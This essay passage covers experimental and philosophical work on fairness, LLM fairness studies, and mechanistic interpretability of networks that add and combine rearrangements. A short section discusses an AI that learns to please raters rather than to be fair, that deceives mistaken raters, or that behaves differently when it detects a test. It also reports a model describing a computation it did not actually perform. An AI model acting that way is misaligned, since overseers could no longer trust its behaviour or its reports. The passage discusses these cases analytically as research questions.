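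When people bargain over their own shares, power matters as well as fairness. *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, a 1977 paper by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth, describes an experiment in which one of three players was a monopolist, like the right-glove owner. Across all conditions combined, the results were close to the Shapley value and far from the core. But the monopolist tended to get less when players could exchange messages or when the experimenters announced how the money had been divided. Without messages, the monopolist's share grew over time.

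### Inequity aversion

The best-known experiment on fairness is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people refuse small ones.

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this by assuming that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players, their formula for how much player i values an outcome is

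Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the amounts the two players receive. The number αᵢ measures how much i dislikes being behind, and βᵢ how much i dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ is no larger than αᵢ and is less than 1.

The formula predicts the lowest share a responder will accept. If the total is 1 and the responder would get s, which is less than half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2s. Accepting is then worth s − α(1 − 2s), while refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

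s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

The lowest acceptable share is a quarter when α is 0.5 and a third when α is 1. It stays below a half however large α gets.

These predictions roughly match the usual results. In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders refused about 16 per cent of offers. But researchers have found exceptions to three other implications of the formula: that responders look only at the final amounts, that the size of the total doesn't matter, and that nobody refuses half or more.

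Armin Falk and colleagues (2003) limited what proposers could offer to test whether responders care only about the amounts. When the proposer kept 8 out of 10 but could have split the money equally, 44 per cent of responders refused. When the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10, 9 per cent refused the same 8–2 split. Responders evidently judged the proposer's choice as well as the outcome.

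Doubling the total doubles every term in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so it should not change the lowest acceptable share. But in villages in north-east India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) found that responders became less likely to refuse low shares as the total rose, and almost never refused them when it was worth many months' wages.

The prediction that nobody refuses an offer of half or more failed when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent in the whaling village of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused almost none of the low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and some responders refused these offers. Accepting a large gift creates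 an obligation in those societies, which may explain the refusals.

Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. A 2010 study of 15 populations by Henrich and colleagues again linked fairer offers to markets, measured by the share of their food that people bought. Players often seemed to treat the unfamiliar game as a version of something they knew. The Orma of Kenya, for example, compared a related game to *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for projects such as schools.

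Much like Julesz's rule about texture, inequity aversion fitted many ordinary cases but failed on cases that researchers designed to test it. Economists can add terms for intentions, high stakes and local customs, but each addition brings the theory closer to the many-mechanisms view. An explanation in terms of everyday exchange would be fairly short, although predicting what members of a society would offer would require a long description of that society.

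### Criteria that cannot all hold

Even exact definitions of fairness can conflict. A well-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its record in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

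The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed that a conflict of this kind is usually unavoidable. In any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. The base rate, p, is the fraction of people who will reoffend. Precision, PPV, is the fraction of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate, FNR, is the fraction of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.

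Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the program has 80 per cent precision and a 20 per cent miss rate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People who will reoffend** | 500 | 200 |
| **Reoffenders the program flags** | 400 | 160 |
| **Everyone the program flags** | 500 | 200 |
| **People wrongly flagged** | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
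| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is thus four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal, the program makes no false accusations, or it catches no one.

Precision matters to a judge reading a score, while the false positive rate matters to an innocent defendant. The conflict between these measures does not by itself prove that "fair" has several meanings, just as "good car" does not have two meanings merely because the safest car is not the cheapest. A single concept of fairness could weigh the different kinds of harm to different people. But someone would then have to specify the weights, and they might depend on as many details as the original judgements did.

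The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) offers a third answer, that most of these criteria have little to do with fairness. In a simplified version of his example, everyone in one room has a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and everyone in another has a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows each coin's exact bias and considers nothing else predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Among people whose coins land tails, the forecaster is therefore wrong about everyone in the first room and no one in the second, yet doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly. The example suggests that unequal error rates are weaker evidence of unfairness than they appear, but real programs don't have information as clear as a coin's bias, and they can inherit unfairness from the police and court records they use.

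Fairness can also conflict with people's interests. Under the Pareto principle, one policy is better than another if everyone would be better off under it. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) report that every leading notion of fairness they examined could conflict with this principle. For example, under a strict rule of equality, giving two people $10 each is better than giving one $15 and the other $20. They conclude that policymakers should consider only people's well-being. Someone could equally conclude that fairness is one of several values and sometimes has to give way to the others.

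### Is fairness arbitrary?

If definitions conflict and societies differ, we might suspect that "fair" means whatever a speaker wants it to mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, discusses this suspicion in *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue in which three strangers find a pie in a forest. Yancy wants equal thirds. Zaire demands half because he is hungry. Xannon proposes to settle the dispute fairly by averaging everyone's proposals, which would give Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each. Yancy objects that this rewards Zaire for being selfish, and Zaire objects that his opinion should count for more.

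Xannon hopes for a procedure that everyone accepts, but people can also disagree about the procedure and about how to settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that fairness therefore can't just mean whatever everyone agrees is fair. If it did, people trying to work out what was fair would have only one another's opinions to think about. In his view the word has some definite content, including equal treatment and concern for the others who want the pie. Demanding the whole pie is unfair even if the person demanding it never accepts a smaller share.

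This is a good reply to the claim that fairness is empty, but it doesn't establish that the content of fairness is simple. Readers of the dialogue found cases where equal shares seemed wrong. One pointed out that nobody would divide insulin equally between diabetics and everyone else. Another asked what would be fair if all three strangers had been poisoned and the only cure was to eat a whole pie. Fairness might still mean equal treatment in such cases, perhaps as an equal chance of getting the antidote, but then we need to know what to equalise.

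Philosophers' short definitions often have the same gap. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses John Broome's proposal that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, even if everyone ends up with nothing. This handles the insulin case easily, because only diabetics have a claim to insulin. But it leaves open what gives someone a claim, and whether need, effort or a promise counts for more. Some computer scientists similarly define a fair program as one that treats similar people similarly. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, denies that this can serve as a definition. Treating everyone equally badly would satisfy it, and deciding which people are similar takes moral judgement. Both definitions are short because most of the complexity is in what counts as a "claim" or as "similar".

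The most influential modern theory, in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), has two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions everyone has a fair chance to obtain, and only if they benefit the worst-off members of society most. Rawls supported these principles by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Under the second principle, unlike under strict equality, $15 for one person and $20 for another would normally be better than $10 each. Rawls gave the first principle priority, so nobody may trade away basic liberties for money. But he meant the principles for a society's main institutions, not for dividing every cake or pair of gloves, so even if he was right, the theory covers only part of what people call fair.

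In *Is Fairness About Clear Fitness Signals?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) tries to find one principle behind these varied intuitions. He observes that the fairest rules for a game are often those that let the most able players win, rather than those that spread the wins evenly. He suggests that social institutions seem fair when success in them reflects genetic fitness. This would explain why people may resent wealth that buys a better education more than success that comes from wit or good looks. It is much less able to explain the intuitions about insulin, or why participants gave money to people who had contributed nothing.

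Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that any such search can succeed. He holds that no finite set of principles settles every moral case, because a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in another. Someone who borrows a book usually has a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from the library. Working longer hours is usually a reason for higher pay, but not if the worker was dragging the job out. Dancy thinks that any exceptions added to a rule would have exceptions of their own.

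Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, mostly in ways that others can understand. This would be a mystery if the examples had nothing in common, so competent speakers must share something learnable. A particularist can accept this and still deny that anyone can write it down as principles, much as people can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

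Kolmogorov complexity helps to separate these positions. If a computer could simulate a person's brain, which is finite, then some finite program would reproduce that person's judgements about fairness. The claim that no finite set of principles exists is therefore probably too strong as a claim about human judgement. This does not refute Dancy, whose claim is about what is right, not only about what people judge to be right. The program might still be billions of bits long, and the reply from Jackson and colleagues does not show that it must be short. The view that the principles of fairness can be learned but are too long to state is, in practice, close to the simple-learner view.

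### What language models have learned

Language models give some support to that view. Nobody wrote a definition of fairness into them, yet they can discuss the glove game, explain why diabetics should get the insulin and predict who will complain about a division. They learned to do this from text and from people's ratings of their answers. Much of the concept can therefore be learned, but this doesn't show whether the network stores it as a few principles or as many cases.

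Their judgements have not always been consistent. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked several models to divide goods between people and compared the results with human choices. The models' divisions often differed from those people preferred, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. But some did much better when they could choose from a list of divisions. A model may therefore recognise a fair division without being able to construct one. This could reflect a weakness in planning or arithmetic as much as in its grasp of fairness.

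The wording of a question can also change a model's moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people moral dilemmas and cooperation problems. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers turned the question around. The human participants did not show this bias. These models are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But a system applying one short definition of fairness should not have changed its verdict with the wording of the question, so these models were evidently doing something else at least part of the time.

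Another way to look for a short definition of fairness is to ask whether a network represents it by an identifiable feature, such as a single direction in its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a related question in hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Models that judged job applicants evenly in simple tests became biased when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this. Karvonen and Marks found directions that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the difference to less than 1 per cent, and always to less than 2.5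 per cent.

That is a useful result, but the features it identifies represent race and gender, not fairness. The researchers supplied the idea of fairness by deciding that those attributes should not affect the outcome. To show that a network has a feature for fairness, researchers would need to find one that responds to unfair wages, rigged games and cheating in queues, even when the word "fair" doesn't appear. Changing that feature should also change the model's judgements in all these cases. If different features governed different cases, that would be evidence for a bundle of rules.

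### Predicting a value and being guided by it

A system can know what people consider fair without caring about it. Con artists rely on this kind of knowledge. In the ultimatum game, a completely selfish proposer who knows that the responder's α is 1 will offer a third, because the responder would reject any smaller offer and leave the proposer with nothing. The offer looks moderately generous, but the proposer makes it only because they have correctly predicted the responder's sense of fairness.

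Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, so a selfish proposer gives nothing. In a 2011 review, Christoph Engel found that people give about 28 per cent on average, less than they usually offer in ultimatum games. So people seem to share partly because they value fairness and partly because they anticipate how others will react. To separate these motives in an AI system, researchers have to observe how it answers when it has no reason to expect a reward or penalty. This is difficult if the system can tell that it is being tested.

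AI safety researchers disagree about how much it helps that models understand human values. Some had worried that nobody could fully specify what people value. Optimists point out that, given a language model, the specification can be short, because a few lines of code can make a system query the model about whether a plan is fair. Critics reply that a few lines of code could also make the system telephone a random person and ask, but that getting an answer wouldn't make the system act on it. Optimists call the comparison misleading because a person on the telephone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and have access to all the system's information.

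The optimists are right that this is progress on specifying goals, but a system does not necessarily acquire the goal that is easy to specify. As a model learns more about the world, many goals become easier for it to represent, including harmful ones. "Do what is fair" and "do what the people rating the answers will call fair" lead to the same behaviour in almost every training example. They can lead to different behaviour when the raters are mistaken or when the system could deceive them. We therefore cannot tell which of the two a system has learned from its record of good fairness judgements.

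Some researchers object that the critics are just as hasty if they insist that a model only predicts fair answers without preferring them. If training reliably changes how a model behaves, that is some evidence about what guides it. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment seemed even-handed until the task included realistic details, so tests of what guides a model need to vary the situation as well as the question.

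## Clean algorithms and collections of heuristics inside trained networks

Tests of behaviour cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look inside a trained network to work out which computations produce its behaviour. They look for circuits, sets of connected components that together do an identifiable job, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Their findings also bear on whether intelligence is simple, because training might produce compact algorithms, large collections of narrow heuristics, or a mixture.

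The networks researchers understand best do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 is 1 more than 12. Similarly, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The delayed success suggested that the network had found a general method, which Nanda and colleagues then identified.

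The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. For a modulus P, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is a frequency, which determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

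cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The cosine and sine are about −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The two identities give a cosine of about −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2, at 102.9°. The table shows the scores of all seven possible answers for this frequency and two others.

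| Frequency | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the correct one, so a little noise could cause a mistake. Adding up several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. The network that added modulo 113 used five.

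Nanda and colleagues found that waves at these five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas did not change accuracy. The network has more than 200,000 weights, and a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does.

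The circle appears in more than one network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves and identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. These results fit the few-principles view, but modular addition has a short solution, and nobody knows whether the same is true of most of what a language model does.

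### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock and found that not every network seemed to use it. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant so that it could not do this. The network still learned to add, but apparently by a method they called the pizza.

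A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on a circle, which gives their midpoint. Modulo 7, the pairs 5 and 4, 0 and 2, and 3 and 6 all add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is closest to. The method is less reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 90 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, but that of 3 and 6 is only 22 per cent of the way.

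The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its output with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 75 per cent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, the wrong formula's 75 per cent might have looked like a reasonable success. One circle alone gave only 33 per cent accuracy, but three together gave 91 per cent, because each worked on some inputs where the others did poorly. Some other networks used no circles.

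McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to bring these methods under one description. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still favours only some of the answers. In the table above, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and the third to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from all three.

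This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 12 for a modulus of a million, to give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

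They tested the account on networks with one to four layers by replacing neurons with fitted waves, and accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent. But they could not explain why one-layer networks with no trainable representation of the numbers use nearly every available frequency, while others use only a few. They also left open how many neurons each frequency needs. Their account is more abstract than the clock or the pizza, which they treat as two ways of carrying out the same plan, so it can be right without showing which of the two a network uses.

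In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers, examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza. The two kinds were nearly identical inside, and both resembled the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

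Nanda and colleagues' account was therefore partly right. Their networks represent numbers as points on circles, and their final scores follow the cosine formula. The disagreement is about the steps in between, which nobody had previously isolated as directly. Researchers were still revising the account almost three years later, even though several experiments had supported it and the network's only task was addition.

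### Networks that combine rearrangements

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. The network is given two of the 120 and must output the one equivalent to doing them in order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes this as completing a multiplication table from some of its entries.

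*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the circle method to this task. According to the paper, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same problem and concluded that the network used a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into sets, such as the 24 that move the first object to third place, and the network combines information about which sets the answer belongs to.

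In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not explained how the neurons work together. They found that the networks represent a rearrangement as a shuffle of a small set of points in space. For five objects, the simplest version uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A circuit built on these points needs 25 neurons, one for each pair, while one built on another set of ten points needs 100. This difference explained why networks learn the first kind of circuit more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because both kinds use matrices of the same size.

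Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation. Running a small network on all 14,400 pairs measures its accuracy, but people who understand how the network works should be able to guarantee much of that accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues turned explanations into programs that compute such guarantees, and applied the programs to 100 trained networks.

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
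|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Explanation by sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Explanation by Stander and colleagues | 0% | Not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the others. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The best explanation therefore applied to about half of the networks, even though they had one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task.

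The guarantee of 0 does not prove Stander and colleagues' explanation wrong, because someone might find a better way to turn it into a program. But they had supported it with interventions, in which they changed parts of the network and checked the effects. When Wu and colleagues tried the same interventions on a network that could not have been working as the explanation described, the effects went in the same direction. An intervention can refute an explanation, but it may provide only weak support for one that passes.

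Mathematicians have since studied what training must produce in such networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers a theory of why networks learn representations built from waves and matrices. If such theories succeed, they would be stronger evidence for the few-principles view on these tasks than any single reverse-engineered network.

### How language models add

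Addition with ordinary numbers is closer to what people use AI for. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a small transformer that had learned only to add. It processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez copied a trained six-digit adder into a larger network and taught that network to subtract. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both tasks, which is encouraging for the separable-parts view.

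A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its method may be less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They first copied activity from one arithmetic problem into another to find which components affected the answer. When they left only these components intact and set the rest to average values, the correct answer kept about 96 per cent of its normal score.

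Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into recognisable types, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

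Narrow rules of this kind can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, a second boosts those that end in 8, and a third boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. No neuron has to identify the answer by itself, and none carries out subtraction the way children learn it at school.

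Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent on average. The drop was usually smaller on other problems. Silencing neurons of several relevant types at once lowered accuracy far more. But people chose the types, and a neuron qualified for one if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. The 96 per cent figure shows only that the researchers had found the right components, not that the heuristics explain 96 per cent of the model's arithmetic.

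In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that language models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle that repeats every 10 records the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 records whether the number is even. They proposed that the model adds by rotating these circles, as in the clock.

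Their main analysis used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters that correctly answered 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with a fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as copying in the model's real representation. They also fitted formulas based on the helix to the inputs of the most important neurons. Using these formulas worked about 75 per cent as well as using the real inputs.

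The third account, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit. A feature on the second path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Together the paths lead to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

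| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main model** | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| **Proposed method** | Many narrow rules | Rotation on a helix | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |
| **Intervention** | Swapping or silencing components and neurons | Replacing real activity with a fitted helix | Suppressing or swapping groups of features |
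| **Share explained** | 96% for the components located | 86% for the number representation, 75% for the neurons | No overall figure for addition |

The disagreement probably arises because the accounts mostly describe different levels. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the circle that repeats every 2, and a neuron for a range of answers can use the line or the circle that repeats every 100. Anthropic's path for the last digit resembles the circle that repeats every 10. Differences between the models do not explain the disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, also examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters.

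But some of the conflict is real. A rotation is one method that works for every pair of numbers, while a bag of heuristics may have gaps and overlaps. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules often fail to respond when they should, and that wrong answers occur when the rules give the correct answer too little support. They regard the circles as only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know how the model combines the two numbers' helices into one for their sum. The helix also explained less when the model had to multiply a number by 1.5 or divide it by 5 and round down, which suggests that the model uses something else as well. The evidence so far is consistent with the model storing numbers compactly but using them in a messier way.

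### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Arithmetic is convenient to study because researchers know in advance which properties of a number might matter. For most of what a language model does, they first have to discover which features it uses. They cannot do this by examining one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as in InceptionV1.

This superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120° from the others. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. The network can treat negative readings as zero, so no information is lost. But if the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, their readings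 fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when only a few features are present at once, as is usual with text, where a sentence is rarely about both Texas and protein folding.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites the activity x of the original network as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the error in this reconstruction plus λ Σᵢ fᵢ, a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. This is close to the sparse coding that produced edge detectors from photographs, with a network's activity in place of the pictures. The directions it finds often correspond to things people can name, such as a city, a programming error or flattery.

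The features depend on how many directions researchers allow and how large they make λ. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared small and large autoencoders. Adding some of a large autoencoder's features to a small one improved the reconstruction, so the small one had missed information. But many of the large one's features were combinations of simpler ones, so it was not simply more complete. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

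The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from a Llama model, changing only those values, and in one large autoencoder only about 30 per cent of the features reappeared. If a network had one natural list of parts, the method should have recovered more of the same list each time. These results weaken the version of the separable-parts view in which the parts already exist and only need to be found. The features can still be useful, just as maps that divide a continent by climate, language or river basin each help with some questions.

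### Readable structure depends on training

The parts researchers find may also depend on how the network was trained. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that drew the same skull, and found that the evolved one was orderly while the one trained by gradient descent was tangled. They call the tangled kind a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because unrelated parts of the picture share weights, so changing one part disturbs others.

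This shows that correct output does not guarantee orderly structure. One possible reason that gradient descent produces such regular circles in networks that add is that these networks have to answer questions they have never seen. The drawing network only had to reproduce one fixed picture, so any weights that did so were good enough. Training settings also matter. When trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied generalised only if training included a penalty on large weights or a similar pressure towards simplicity. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too.

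If structure depends on training, designers could train for structure that people can understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, so researchers had fewer paths to trace.

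One of the tasks was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The researchers found a simple circuit that does this. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another encodes which kind it is. Later in the network, an attention step locates the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, and the model then produces the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections.

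On a set of simple tasks like this one, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed number of weights, sparser models were easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a leading language model uses.

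These models show that a network can do at least some language tasks with clean circuits, but not that ordinary models contain hidden versions of the same circuits. Part of the extra compute they need may be due to today's chips, which handle scattered weights inefficiently. But tangled networks may also be more efficient because they let many computations share the same weights, in which case some of the tangling is useful.

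### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues applied interpretability methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that nobody designed to be interpretable. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features and used it to build a partial copy of the model from components that people can name. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular prompt.

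When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, which help to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. But the model also has a shortcut that leads more directly from Dallas to Austin, so even a simple question can involve two mechanisms. In about half the poems the researchers examined, the model picked out possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began to write a line.

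The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure can't be soundly converted into a percentage of the whole model's behaviour, because they chose the prompts and say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their partial copy of the model also does not match the original exactly, and they took the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them.

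The strict tests from small networks also do not carry over easily. Wu and colleagues could compare their guarantees with the results on all 14,400 inputs, but nobody can list every prompt a chatbot might receive. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* still uses tasks based on the same 120 rearrangements, with 8,640 test pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Explaining how a model handles one prompt can establish that a mechanism exists, but it cannot rule out that the model uses a different mechanism on the next prompt. Someone would need to rule that out before relying on the model in an untested situation.

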